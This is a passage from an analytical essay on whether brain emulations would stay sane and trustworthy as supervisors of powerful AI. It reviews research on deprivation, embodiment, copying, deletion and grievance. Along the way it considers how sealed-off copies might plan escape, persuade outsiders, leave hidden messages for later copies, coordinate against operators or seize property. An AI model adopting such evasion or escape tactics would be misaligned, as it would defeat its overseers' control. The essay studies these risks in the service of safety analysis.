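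An emulation can be sealed off and still have company. The main security risk is in what gets out, so books and news can go in at fairly little risk. Emulations can also be sealed off as a team without any extra connection to the outside, though they could help one another plan an escape. Conversation with outsiders is harder to allow, because every outgoing message is a chance to persuade somebody. Operators could delay the messages and read them first. The CHAPEA crews show that people can live with delayed messages for a year, but those crews could talk to each other while they waited.

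A known end date is even harder to offer. The CHAPEA volunteers could count down the days to their release, but operators can honestly give a sealed emulation the same comfort only if they are willing to open the system on a set date, whatever they have learned about the emulation by then.

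## Life without a biological body

A prisoner in solitary confinement can still pace the cell, feel hungry and hear a door slam, but an emulation can do these things only if its operators give it a robotic or simulated body. People who call emulations "disembodied" often fail to distinguish four conditions that could affect a mind very differently.

| Condition | What the emulation lacks | Nearest human case |
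|---|---|---|
| No sensory input | Sight, hearing and touch | Volunteers in dark, silent rooms |
| No ability to act | Movement and speech | People with locked-in syndrome |
| No signals from inside the body | Heartbeat, breath, hunger | None that comes close |
| A crude or wrong body | Sensations that match what the brain expects | Amputees with phantom limbs |

An emulation connected only to cameras and microphones, for example, could see and hear but would have no hands and no heartbeat.

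### Stone Age minds

The most pessimistic forecast is in Eli Dourado's *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, a reply to Hanson. Dourado argues that humans evolved for the forager life of the Paleolithic and are already badly suited to grain, sweets and desk work. Culture can adapt quickly to new conditions, but physiology changes slowly, and an emulation's would not evolve at all. Since an emulation can't get cancer or heart disease, its main health problem would be mental illness.

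Dourado argues that modern life already strains human minds, and says that 15% of people in developed countries are severely depressed. Operators could help an emulation by simulating a Paleolithic diet and the signals a brain gets from sunlight and exercise. But he thinks losing the body is a much bigger change than moving from foraging to an office. For every factor the operators allow for, there may be thousands that nobody has considered. He therefore expects emulations to go insane quickly, and doubts that later attempts would go much better, if it were ethical to make any.

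The depression figure can't support such a strong conclusion. Even if it is right, 85% of people are not severely depressed, and Dourado gives no figure for foragers to compare it with. A bigger change is also not always more harmful. Astronauts live for months in weightlessness, which no forager ever experienced. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* (Marazziti, Russomanno and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on reduced sensation, reports problems with mood, concentration and sleep among astronauts, but nothing like general insanity.

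Dourado makes a stronger case about the factors nobody has considered. Sailors on long voyages once died of scurvy with food in the hold, because nobody knew they needed vitamin C. An emulation might need some signal from the gut or the skin just as badly. Copying an ordinary human body and house would meet some of these unknown needs by accident, but fewer than a real body and house do, because a simulation contains only what somebody put into it.

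### The argument from embodied cognition

Embodied cognition is the view that thought and emotion depend on the whole body as well as the brain. William James proposed an early version in 1884, when he argued that people feel afraid because they tremble, rather than the reverse. *The preparatory set*, a paper on stress and trauma, describes a related sequence in which lower parts of the brain rapidly prepare a person to respond to events by adjusting posture, muscle tone, internal organs, motivation and attention. This preparation influences the conscious judgement that follows.

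If people rely on bodily feelings to make decisions, an emulation without a body might stay sane and still have worse judgement. Suppose the original person was an engineer whose stomach tightened whenever a plan looked too good. Without that feeling, the emulation might approve plans that the engineer would have checked again. Because the emulation would seem calm, its supervisors might not realise that it had lost the caution they chose the engineer for.

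But a brain gets information about its body only through nerve signals and what the blood carries, such as hormones and oxygen. If a computer supplied the same inputs at the same times, a faithful emulation should react as the living brain would. On this reasoning, embodied cognition is an argument for building a good simulated body. Some of its defenders would add that the body does part of the thinking. If so, the operators would have to model that part too.

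Caitlin Lienkaemper, one of the neuroscientists interviewed by the McGovern Institute, raises an objection that better signals would not resolve: "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts." She adds that she values her connection to nature and to other people. An emulation walking in a simulated forest would know that nothing there was alive. It might grieve for real forests, but grief alone would not necessarily make it untrustworthy.

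### No sensory input

The best-known experiments on sensory deprivation took place at McGill University, where William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott published early results in 1954. They paid volunteers to lie on a cot and do nothing. The volunteers wore frosted goggles that let in light but no shapes, and cardboard cuffs that reached past their fingertips, and they heard only a fan. They were comfortable and could eat whenever they asked, but they were surprisingly unwilling to stay. They had vivid hallucinations, did worse on tests of thinking and perception, and wanted any stimulation, however silly. In a McGill thesis, *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (1955), Doane proposed that normal perception depends on a continual supply of varied sensations, and that a brain without one may hallucinate.

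The US Army paid for a larger test, partly because of reports about how captivity had affected American prisoners in Korea. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) describes the test, in which 176 soldiers, chosen at random from 401 volunteers, went into dark, soundproof cubicles for up to four days. An equal number of volunteers lived almost normally. The men in the cubicles had a bed, food and a toilet, and could leave whenever they asked. Sixty-five of them (37%) left early, mostly because of boredom and restlessness. Some became convinced that pictures had flashed on the walls, and others thought somebody was hiding in the room.

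Compared with the other volunteers, the men in the cubicles were worse at thinking of words and at repeatedly subtracting seven, but better at remembering digits and at staying alert for sounds. They recovered quickly, and only one or two still felt tense or apprehensive the next day. The result most relevant to trust is that the cubicle made the less intelligent men easier to sway with simple propaganda. An emulation cut off from its senses might likewise be easier to persuade, though the men were also alone, which may have contributed.

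Some of the effects may have come from the volunteers' expectations. In *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate*, Orne (1966) describes an experiment in which ten people spent four hours, without any sensory deprivation, in a well-lit room with a comfortable chair, a desk, food, water and some optional sums. Beforehand, the researchers screened them for illness, had them sign a legal release and showed them a red panic button. Another group spent four hours under the same conditions without these precautions. In later tests, the two groups differed in ways that earlier researchers had attributed to sensory deprivation. Orne concluded that the precautions could account for many of the reported effects, but he did not rule out that deprivation has effects of its own.

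Myers and colleagues had checked for this by asking 120 similar soldiers to spend half an hour in the cubicles and predict what four days would be like. These soldiers correctly predicted the low mood, but on a questionnaire about 23 kinds of experience, including dreams, anger and hunger, they were right about only five and predicted the opposite of what the isolated men reported on eight. Expectations may therefore explain some of the general unhappiness, but they do not easily explain the particular experiences those men reported.

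More recent experiments also suggest that sensory deprivation has a real effect. Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014), in *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, tested 36 people in a secluded office and in a room without light or sound. Distorted perceptions and loss of pleasure increased slightly in the office and further in the dark, silent room. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* offers initial evidence that such experiences are real changes in perception rather than just a greater readiness in some people to report them. People already prone to hallucinations had the most, so operators could reduce the risk by scanning people who are less prone to them.

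Similar conditions can also be pleasant. In flotation therapy, people lie in a dark, quiet pool of warm water with enough Epsom salt to keep them afloat. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST*, gave 50 people with anxiety disorders a session of up to an hour. Their anxiety fell by more than two standard deviations, a very large drop, but the study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from floating. Garland, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST*, offered 75 anxious and depressed people six sessions in either a pool or a reclining chair, and none came to serious harm. One group could choose how long to float, up to two hours, and stayed for 75 minutes on average.

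A dark, quiet place can soothe people for an hour, but more than a third of the soldiers left a similar one within four days. Marazziti and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends heavily on how long the deprivation lasts and whether people chose it. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, an hour's float would take under four seconds of outside time, and the soldiers' four days would take under six minutes. An operator who disconnected its cameras and microphones for six minutes to fix a fault, and forgot to pause it first, would subject it to more than four days of deprivation.

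Longer deprivation might also change the emulation itself. Marazziti and colleagues cite a study in which sighted people wore blindfolds for five days, and the visual areas of their brains began to respond to other senses. An emulation that could learn as people do would presumably reorganise in the same way.

Hallucinations alone would not show that an emulation had become psychotic. People who are losing their sight but have no mental illness sometimes see detailed figures that aren't there, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. Operators could record every signal they sent to the emulation, so if it saw a stranger in its room, they could check whether the simulation had put one there.

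### No ability to act

In an online exchange that followed *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one participant claimed that an upload would need the illusion of a body and a stimulating environment to stay sane or even communicate. Another replied that some injured people can move and feel almost none of their body, yet are unhappy rather than insane and can still communicate. The first conceded the point but noted that few people are completely locked in without any rich sensory experience, and thought that nobody really knows what happens in the minds of those who are. The first participant also suggested that emulating the whole head, including the sensory cells, might make sight and hearing easier to provide.

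The two were talking about different conditions. A paralysed person who can see and hear is good evidence that a mind can survive without moving, but weak evidence about a mind with no senses. The reply may also have overstated how unhappy such people are.

In locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, a person is awake and thinks normally but can't speak or move the limbs. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) analysed 65 replies to a questionnaire sent to 168 members of a French patients' association. The respondents had been locked in for a median of eight years. Each rated their life on a scale from −5, as bad as the worst time they had ever known, to +5, as good as the best time before the stroke. Forty-seven people (72%)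 gave a rating of 0 or higher, which the researchers counted as happy, and half of these chose +3 or more. The other 18 were mostly very unhappy, with a median rating of −4.

More than 60% of the people invited did not supply usable answers, and they may have been the worst off. The share of invited people who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all of these people were unhappy, to 89%, if all of them were happy. Bruno and colleagues thought most of the likely biases made the results look too good. For example, people who skipped the well-being questions had more pain than those who answered, and everyone needed a helper to fill in the form, which may have discouraged complaints. Only half of the people who called themselves happy wanted doctors to revive them if their heart stopped.

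People who had been locked in for longer were happier. They may have adapted, or the unhappiest may have died sooner. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) partly addressed this by surveying the same 39 people in 2007 and 2013. Nearly three quarters reported that their quality of life had stayed the same or improved, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, and how disabled they were at the start did not predict how they felt six years later. The comparison still leaves out anyone who died in between. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) notes that patients' quality of life tends to be better than carers and relatives assume. Operators should therefore not judge an emulation's life by imagining themselves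 in its place.

These surveys support the claim that people can stay sane without much movement, and that many can be content. They don't cover people who can't act at all. In Bruno and colleagues' sample, 70% had regained some limb movement and 55% some speech, and those who had regained speech were more likely to be happy. It would be relatively easy to give an emulation a voice, or at least a keyboard. An emulation that runs a power grid would also be acting all day, even without hands.

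### No signals from inside the body

People in a flotation pool or with locked-in syndrome still have a heartbeat, breathe and digest food. Floating even seems to make people more aware of these processes. *The Elicitation of Relaxation and Interoceptive Awareness Using Floatation Therapy* studied this in anxious people, for whom feeling their heartbeat and breath may be part of why floating relaxes them. *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* found that 49% of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those in pain said they had not told the clinical staff. Even when the spinal cord is cut, the brain still receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut through the vagus nerve, which runs outside the spinal cord.

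Nobody knows what a healthy human mind would do without any signals from the body, and leaving them out could itself cause distress. Pressure sensors in the arteries of the neck fire more when blood pressure rises and less when it falls. If the operators set these inputs to zero, a faithful model of the brain might react as if the body were bleeding to death. Its brainstem might also keep sending commands to breathe without receiving any sign that air had arrived, which could feel like suffocation. An emulation that felt this way from its first second could hardly think about anything else.

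The operators could send a steady, healthy heartbeat signal instead, but that might be strange too, because a person's heart speeds up in danger and slows down afterwards. If embodied cognition is right, an emulation whose heart never changed pace might feel less fear than the original person, or find its own fear unconvincing. Either could make it reckless in an emergency.

An emulation could probably do without some bodily signals. Few of the soldiers in the cubicles missed smoking, although many had expected to. Myers and colleagues attributed this to the lack of reminders in the cubicles. An emulation might manage without hunger if nothing in its surroundings made it think of food, but that is a guess. Leaving out heartbeat and breathing seems much riskier.

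### A crude or wrong body

People who lose a limb usually go on feeling it. Nearly 93% of the cases in a list of 1,576 amputations that Doane describes involved a phantom limb. Some people can bend and straighten the phantom limb at will, and some still feel a ring on a missing finger. An emulation with no body might therefore feel that it had one, and might also feel things its original used to wear, such as a watch.

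An emulation without a body might feel a phantom one, which could be reassuring or horrible. One researcher found pain in as many as 75% of phantom limbs, though another's estimate was much lower. Phantoms can also change shape, and their fingers can seem to shrink. In a study of 24 children, none who lost a limb before the age of six developed a phantom, which suggests that the brain has to learn what body it has. An emulation of an adult would already have learned this and would expect the body it remembered.

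The brain can also accept a substitute body part quickly. In the rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen reported in 1998, a volunteer looks at a rubber hand while their real one lies hidden behind a screen. An experimenter strokes both hands in sync with paintbrushes. After a few minutes, many volunteers feel the touch on the rubber hand, and some say it seems to be their own. The rubber hand doesn't have to look very realistic, but the illusion is much weaker if the brushes move out of sync, so that what the volunteer sees doesn't match what they feel.

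Operators might therefore do better to get the timing of a simple body right than to make it look detailed. But the illusion lasts only minutes and involves one hand, so it can't show whether someone would accept an entire artificial body for years. Weightlessness is a better guide to long-term adaptation because it changes how the whole body behaves. Marazziti and colleagues report that astronauts' brains seem to adapt to it, but that the adaptation may cause trouble with movement and perception back on Earth. Similarly, an emulation used to a slightly wrong simulated body might be clumsy at first when controlling a robot.

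A body that keeps sending signals the brain doesn't expect could do more lasting harm. Marazziti and colleagues suggest that such mismatches can produce derealisation, a feeling that the outside world is unreal, and depersonalisation, a feeling of detachment from oneself. People with disorders of the inner ear, which helps control balance, have these feelings more often than other people. An emulation might have them all the time if its simulated feet always touched the floor a moment late. An emulated supervisor that feels nothing is real may stop caring what happens to the people it is supposed to protect.

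### What a good simulated body would remove

The evidence of harm is clearest for long, unwanted loss of all sensation, which is also one of the easiest conditions to prevent. Even a plain simulated room with things to see, hear and touch would be far better than no sensation at all. Being unable to act is less dangerous, at least for someone who can see, hear and communicate, and a simulated body would solve that problem too. Losing the body's internal signals could be the most dangerous of all, because a brain might treat missing signals from the heart or lungs as an emergency. A simulated body that supplied those signals would remove the danger only if they rose and fell roughly as they do in a real body.

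The remaining risk is that the simulated body is wrong in some way that matters. Dourado's argument is strongest here, since nobody knows all the signals that keep a person sane. But he treats every unknown factor as a likely cause of insanity, while the evidence from amputees, astronauts and locked-in patients suggests that minds can tolerate some very large changes to the body. A good simulated body would probably prevent most of the breakdowns he predicts, though it might leave an emulation feeling slightly unreal or a little less cautious than the person who was scanned.

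The operators could look for the worst errors by running the emulation for a few subjective seconds, asking whether it could breathe, and pausing it while they made changes. This would catch suffocation but not a feeling of unreality that took months to develop. Each failed trial might also put the emulation through a few seconds of terror.

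## Mass copying, deletion and grievance against the operators

People do their best work for only part of the day because they get tired, distracted or bored, and they have to sleep. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how the operators of an emulation could avoid these limits. They would save its state regularly and use the state in which it worked best as a template. For each short task, they would start a copy from the template, let it do the task, and then delete it to free the hardware for another fresh copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

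For a longer job, the operators could let an emulation learn what the job required, save it again and split the remaining work into short pieces. They could also teach thousands or millions of copies the same subject in different ways, use the copy that learned best as the next template, and delete the others.

Hanson calls short-lived copies "spurs" and predicts that most emulations will be spurs. At 1,000 times human speed, an hour's task takes 3.6 seconds of outside time, so an operator who always had 100 spurs running such tasks would delete 2.4 million a day. Spurs wouldn't suit some jobs, because deleting a worker would also delete what it had learned. Hanson told a commenter on the economics site Econlib that workers in many jobs gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers.

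### Superorganisms

All this works smoothly only if the copies cooperate. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Members would accept deletion, whereas "self-concerned individuals would prefer to escape". He expects superorganisms to take over an unregulated market. Operators would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of renting hardware, and then even a modest productivity advantage would let one group outbid the rest.

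Deletion would also be a safety measure. A copy starts with the motives of its template, which the operators can test at length, but experience might change those motives. Operators worried about how a mind might change over a thousand subjective years could delete every copy within an hour, before its motives have time to drift.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that he thinks ordinary contracts and property rights would achieve most of what Shulman wants from self-sacrifice. An emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed, including that it would end when the copy could no longer pay for it. Such deals would favour people who accept them peacefully, without requiring devotion to a group. Hanson also points out that evolution and culture have long been adapting human minds to loyal teams. Pushing them further would probably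 sacrifice something else, such as mental agility.

Complete calm about deletion might not be desirable in a guardian. Shulman imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. People who cared about their own survival would see this as a disaster. A superorganism could use the spoils to replace its lost members, so its members would consider the losses no worse than an ordinary day's deletions. Putting such a group in charge of weapons would therefore remove one of the usual reasons for caution.

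### Deletion as lost memory

Shulman's main answer to why a sane person would agree to be copied and deleted comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is Relation R rather than being the same person. Relation R is psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember nothing about being 8, but she remembers being 60, when she remembered being 40, and so on back.

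Suppose operators save an emulation at nine o'clock, run a copy that works until ten, and then delete that copy. A second copy, started from the same saved state, continues with every memory, plan and attachment the first had at nine, but no memory of the hour the first spent working. Shulman, drawing on a 1994 essay by Hanson, says that someone who cares about psychological similarity might find this no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of carousing.

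The comparison works best for short lives, since a copy deleted after an hour has had only an hour of experience that the surviving copy lacks. If the deleted copy had run for ten years, the survivor would lack ten years of friendships, skills and changes of mind, and by Parfit's own standard the loss would be much greater. The argument also fails if the operators delete the template and every copy, because nobody would be left to have Relation R to any of them.

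Some copies may care about their own survival in particular. The University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics explains why several copies cannot all be strictly identical to the original. If they were, they would also be identical to each other, so one could not die while the others lived. The blog compares them to twins formed when an early embryo splits. A deleted copy is therefore a separate individual that stops existing. Parfit could agree, because he thought identity was not what mattered, but his theory would not comfort a copy that thought identity did matter.

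Philosophers themselves disagree. Shulman cites the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which included a question about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. The 2020 survey included the same question and another about replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

| Question | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
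| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020, comparable departments | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020, all respondents | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Uploading, 2020, all respondents | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

About twice as many philosophers think uploading would kill a person as think the person would survive. People who volunteered for it would presumably be more optimistic, so emulations might include unusually many people who agree with Parfit. But psychologists have found that people who fear death more also tend to approve more of mind uploading. The volunteers could therefore hold a comforting theory and still be unusually afraid of death.

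Neither survey question describes a spur's situation. As Shulman notes, the teletransporter question is about a person's future self, whereas a spur has to take comfort in a sibling copy that branched off before the spur's own hour began. A philosopher could consistently expect to survive the teletransporter and still regard the deletion of one copy among many as a death.

### Whether the belief would calm a copy facing deletion

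Parfit wrote that his own death seemed less bad to him once he had come to hold his view, but a 2018 study by Shaun Nichols and colleagues suggests that others may not get the same comfort. It compared attitudes to death among Westerners, Hindus, lay Buddhists and Tibetan Buddhist monastics. The monastics denied most strongly that a continuing self exists, a belief close to Parfit's, so the researchers expected them to fear death less. They feared it more than any other group did, and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer. Perhaps people who fear death are drawn to monasteries, and the monastics would have been more frightened without the doctrine. Still, they had studied the idea seriously, while an operator would be relying on someone who might only have read a consent form.

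Research on people close to death is more reassuring. Amelia Goranson and colleagues (2017) compared blog posts by people dying of cancer or motor neurone disease with posts by people who imagined they were dying. The patients wrote more positively and less negatively, and their posts became more positive as death approached. The last words of prisoners awaiting execution were also more positive than those written by people asked to imagine being in that position.

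Operators who imagine being a spur may therefore overestimate how frightening it is. But patients who write blogs may be coping unusually well, and prisoners' last words are often meant for their families. Both groups also had months or years to prepare, whereas a copy that learns about its deletion halfway through an hour-long task has thirty minutes. Operators could address this by saving the template after the person had come to terms with the arrangement. Every copy would then start out having accepted its deletion, if the person's calm was genuine.

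Terror management theory, an influential theory in social psychology, holds that people cling more tightly to their group's values when they think about their own death. If so, copies that often thought about deletion might unite against the biological people who ran them. In a typical experiment, some volunteers write about their own death while others do something neutral. All of them then rate one essay that praises their country and another that criticises it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly.

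*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) tried to reproduce a classic 1994 result of this kind with 2,220 participants in 21 laboratories. Some laboratories had help from the original researchers. None of the conditions produced the effect, and the average difference was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports further failed replications.

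The evidence for a narrower part of the theory is stronger. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, asked more than 3,400 people in 11 countries to write about either their own death or dental pain, then gave them word puzzles such as COFF followed by two blanks, which could make "coffee" or "coffin". People who had written about death produced more death-related words, especially if they did the puzzles straight away. Mentioning deletion to a copy would therefore probably make it think about death for a while, but there is no reliable evidence that this would turn it against outsiders.

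The volunteers in these experiments expected to go home afterwards. No experiment comes close to the position of a copy due to be deleted at ten o'clock. Panic may well be rarer than most people would guess, but at 2.4 million deletions a day, even a one-in-a-million rate would mean two or three panics a day.

### What a copy learns when it wakes

In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky tells a short story about a digital person with a deadline at work. The person orders a temporary copy, half-listens while the company explains the arrangement, and goes to bed. They wake up in a hotel room and join a video call, where another version of them asks for the first half of a report. The one in the hotel protests, "I didn't want to BE the copy!"

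The copy fears that it will die when the day is over. The caller denies this, saying the copy will go to sleep and go on living as the original, without any memory of its day in the hotel. If the copy refuses to work, the same thing will happen, except that the report will be late. The caller then makes better offers. The copy can do the work and then retire to a pleasant community that runs very slowly to keep the cost down. Or it can live on at normal speed like an identical twin, though neither it nor the original may ever make a temporary copy again. Karnofsky expects most people to have this conversation in their heads before they decide, perhaps in consultations the company requires.

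His story shows a weakness in Hanson's contracts. Suppose someone authorises 1,000 temporary copies, expecting to be the one who stays. Afterwards 1,001 people remember giving permission, and 1,000 of them are about to lose by it. Those 1,000 never really considered the life they now have. Honest consent would require the person to assume they will almost certainly wake up in the hotel room, and to agree anyway.

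The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, is about a project that depends on keeping the copy ignorant. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first usable brain scan, made from Miguel Acevedo. He was scanned before anyone knew what people would do with uploads, so he wakes up cheerful and eager to help. Most later uploads know what is coming and wake up terrified. Operators therefore keep using Acevedo for decades and give him a false date, so that he thinks he is taking part in early research. When they give him dull work, he does it well for a few hundred subjective hours, then gets worse at it and eventually rebels.

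"Lena" describes a kind of cooperation that would be easy to mistake for loyalty, though as fiction it can't show how a real upload would behave. Acevedo's copies help because they hold a false belief about their situation, and each could discover the truth. The operators can delete every copy before it does and start again with one that still trusts them, but each deletion gives the next copy more reason to resent them if it ever finds out.

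### Copying only the docile

The economist Bryan Caplan objected to fears of this sort in his 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book. Hanson often reasons that emulations will behave as people generally do in similar situations, but he also expects operators to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asks why operators wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. He concludes that emulations selected so heavily for docility would pose no serious threat to humanity, even in the long run.

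This weakens any argument based on how the average person would react. Operators need only one suitable person among billions. If she is content to work for an hour and then stop, it doesn't matter that most people would hate it. Whether anyone can identify such a person in advance is a question about selection as a safeguard.

But docility does not make someone trustworthy, because a person who obeys whoever is in charge will also obey a thief who has stolen the password. A supervisor of powerful AI must be able to refuse an order and report a superior. If Hanson is right that extreme team loyalty reduces mental agility, the most obedient candidates may also be among the worst at noticing that something has gone wrong.

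Another of Caplan's criticisms gives a reason to doubt that his docile workers would stay docile. He asks why operators wouldn't motivate emulations by threatening them with pain, hunger or sudden death. Hanson argues in his book that pain must be a poor motivator in advanced jobs, because employers so rarely use it. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard partly because they feared execution. An emulation usually can't quit. Operators wouldn't need threats if their workers were perfectly docile, and threatening them would give even humble workaholics a reason for resentment.

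Caplan's own arithmetic suggests that docility would also have to be extremely reliable. He supposes that each generation of fast emulations has only a 0.5% chance of seizing the property of biological humans. About a hundred generations could pass in one year in the outside world, so the chance of a seizure within that year is around 40%.

### Dependence and grievance

A copy could be calm about deletion and still have many grievances against its operators. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability to explain why. One party is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other party, which is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so people are less vulnerable if they have several independent suppliers, need the thing less, or are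 protected by rules that limit a supplier's freedom to refuse.

An emulation would be almost as vulnerable as anyone could be. It needs hardware to exist, its operators may be the only people who can provide it, and perhaps no law requires them to. Anyone with access to the system could erase, alter or secretly copy the emulation. Adults also make themselves vulnerable to friends, lovers and airline pilots, but they choose to, and most can survive the loss of a friend. Chomanski considers a very small child the nearest comparison. An emulation, though, would have an adult's mind, and its dependence might never end.

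He illustrates the moral problem with a genie who offers to bring a frozen embryo to life for a man called Balthasar. The genie will also implant an indestructible device that lets Balthasar change the resulting person's moods and intelligence, or kill them, at the press of a button. Balthasar could accept the offer if everyone always acted justly, but accepting would be monstrous if everyone enjoyed cruelty. Real people fall between these extremes, so the answer depends on how well institutions restrain people like Balthasar.

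Operators might answer that the person agreed to all this before the scan. Chomanski thinks a new being cannot consent to its own creation, but he allows that if uploading preserves personal identity, people could arrange protection for their emulated lives in advance. If the emulation is the same person, the original's agreement may bind it, but it also has a claim to the original's house and savings.

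Operators could give an emulation several good reasons for resentment, and Parfit's view would answer few of them.

| What the operators do | What a calm copy could resent | Whether Parfit's view helps |
|---|---|---|
| Start 10,000 copies when the original person agreed to one | They took far more than anyone gave them | No |
| Lie about the date, the number of copies or the deletion | They prevented it from making an informed choice | No |
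| Withhold company, rest or running time to get more work | They exploited needs that only they could meet | No |
| Threaten it with pain | They used cruelty because it could not leave | No |
| Delete it after an hour although it asked to go on | They ignored a wish they could have granted | Partly, because most of what it valued continues |
| Delete it after ten years | They destroyed memories and attachments that no other copy has | Very little |

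Panic, unlike grievance, does not require someone to blame. A copy might panic just as badly if an earthquake were about to destroy its hardware. A panicking copy thinks poorly and is usually easy to spot, while an aggrieved one may keep working well, as many of the employees who sabotaged their companies' computers did. Operators might be able to tell which they were dealing with by cancelling the deletion. Panic should fade once the danger has passed, but an aggrieved copy might still resent the operators for what they did with the other 9,999 copies.

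A spur that runs for an hour would have little time to plan revenge, but it could leave a message for the next copy, hidden where that copy would think to look. The next copy would probably believe the message because it would have the same memories and habits of mind. Deleting a copy erases what it learned about its operators only if nothing it wrote survives.

Chomanski considers licences for the people who create emulations, inspections and punishments for abuse, but doubts that officials would be any more reliable than the operators. He prefers competition, which would let emulations leave anyone who treated them badly. They would spend part of their wages on paying rival agencies to protect them, or choose which country's laws to live under. This might suit an emulation with a long career, but a copy that lives for an hour would hardly have time to compare its options, and operators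 would be reluctant to let an emulation that supervises a dangerous AI leave with everything it knows.

### Ten thousand copies of the same weakness

If one emulation becomes aggrieved, its colleagues might be able to deal with it. This is harder if they are all copies of the same person, because they may all fail together. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 copies of one person, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing badly on any given day. If the failures have separate causes, about ten copies fail each day, and the other 9,990 can notice and stop them. More than 20 copies would fail on fewer than 1 day in 500.

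If all 10,000 copies have the same weak point and meet the same trigger, each copy's risk of failing on a given day is still 0.1%. But any failure then affects all of them at once, leaving no healthy copy to catch it.

| | Separate causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | About 1 in 22,000 | 99.9% |
| Chance that all fail on a given day | Effectively zero | 0.1% |
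| Chance that all fail together at least once in a year | Effectively zero | 31% |

The average is the same in both cases, so it can't show which kind of risk the operator faces. With one shared cause, the operator has a 69% chance of getting through the year without a single failure, and might mistake that record for proof that the copies are safe.

Real risks would combine shared and separate causes. Suppose 99% of each copy's risk comes from separate causes and only 1% from a shared one. The chance that all the copies fail on a given day is then 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 275 over a year. A small shared weakness therefore accounts for nearly all the risk that every copy fails, however many copies watch one another.

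Some problems would affect only one copy, such as a difficult task, a fault in its simulated room or an unpleasant visitor. Grievances are more likely to spread, because a fact such as "the operators lied to us" is true for every copy. Copies that did not rebel might still sympathise with those that did and decline to report them. Ten failures among 10,000 copies would then be harder to contain than their small number suggests.

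Shulman's protection against drifting values makes this worse. Replacing every copy after an hour keeps its motives close to those the operators tested, but also keeps the copies as alike as possible. Copies that ran for years in different jobs would be more likely to disagree with one another, but the operators would know less about each of them.

The readiness for self-sacrifice that makes a superorganism so productive would also make it a formidable opponent. Its members are loyal to their shared aims, which may not include the operators' aims. If they came to see the operators as the enemy, each could guess what the others would do without sending a message, and the threat of deletion would not deter them. However, Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that even creatures with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly, and that copies doing different jobs will adapt in different ways.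 Ten thousand angry copies might therefore be bad at fighting the operators together, but they could still all stop guarding whatever the operators had asked them to guard.

Mixing copies of different people would help. Shulman suggests enforcing treaties between rival superorganisms in a similar way, with joint teams of inspectors who could each alert the outside world independently. If two groups of copies each had a 0.1% daily chance of total failure from unrelated causes, both would fail on the same day only once in a million days on average. But the causes would be related if the operators had deceived both groups.

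Copying makes one kind of testing more informative, because a weakness found in one copy is present in all of them. But finding what triggers the weakness is difficult. If 1 in 1,000 situations would trigger the failure, operators would need to test about 3,000 different situations for a 95% chance of finding one. Putting 3,000 copies through the same situation would reveal little more than testing one copy. Each test would probably end with another deletion, and the most informative tests would involve staged betrayals that later copies could justly resent if they learned of them.

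## Faulty emulations and the deliberate dulling of distress

A faithful copy of a healthy person might break down because of the life it leads, but a faulty copy might be ill from the start, however well its operators treat it. Operators might also deliberately alter a copy to spare it pain or keep it stable. A faulty or altered copy would differ from the person the operators had decided to trust.

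### How a copy could work and still be ill

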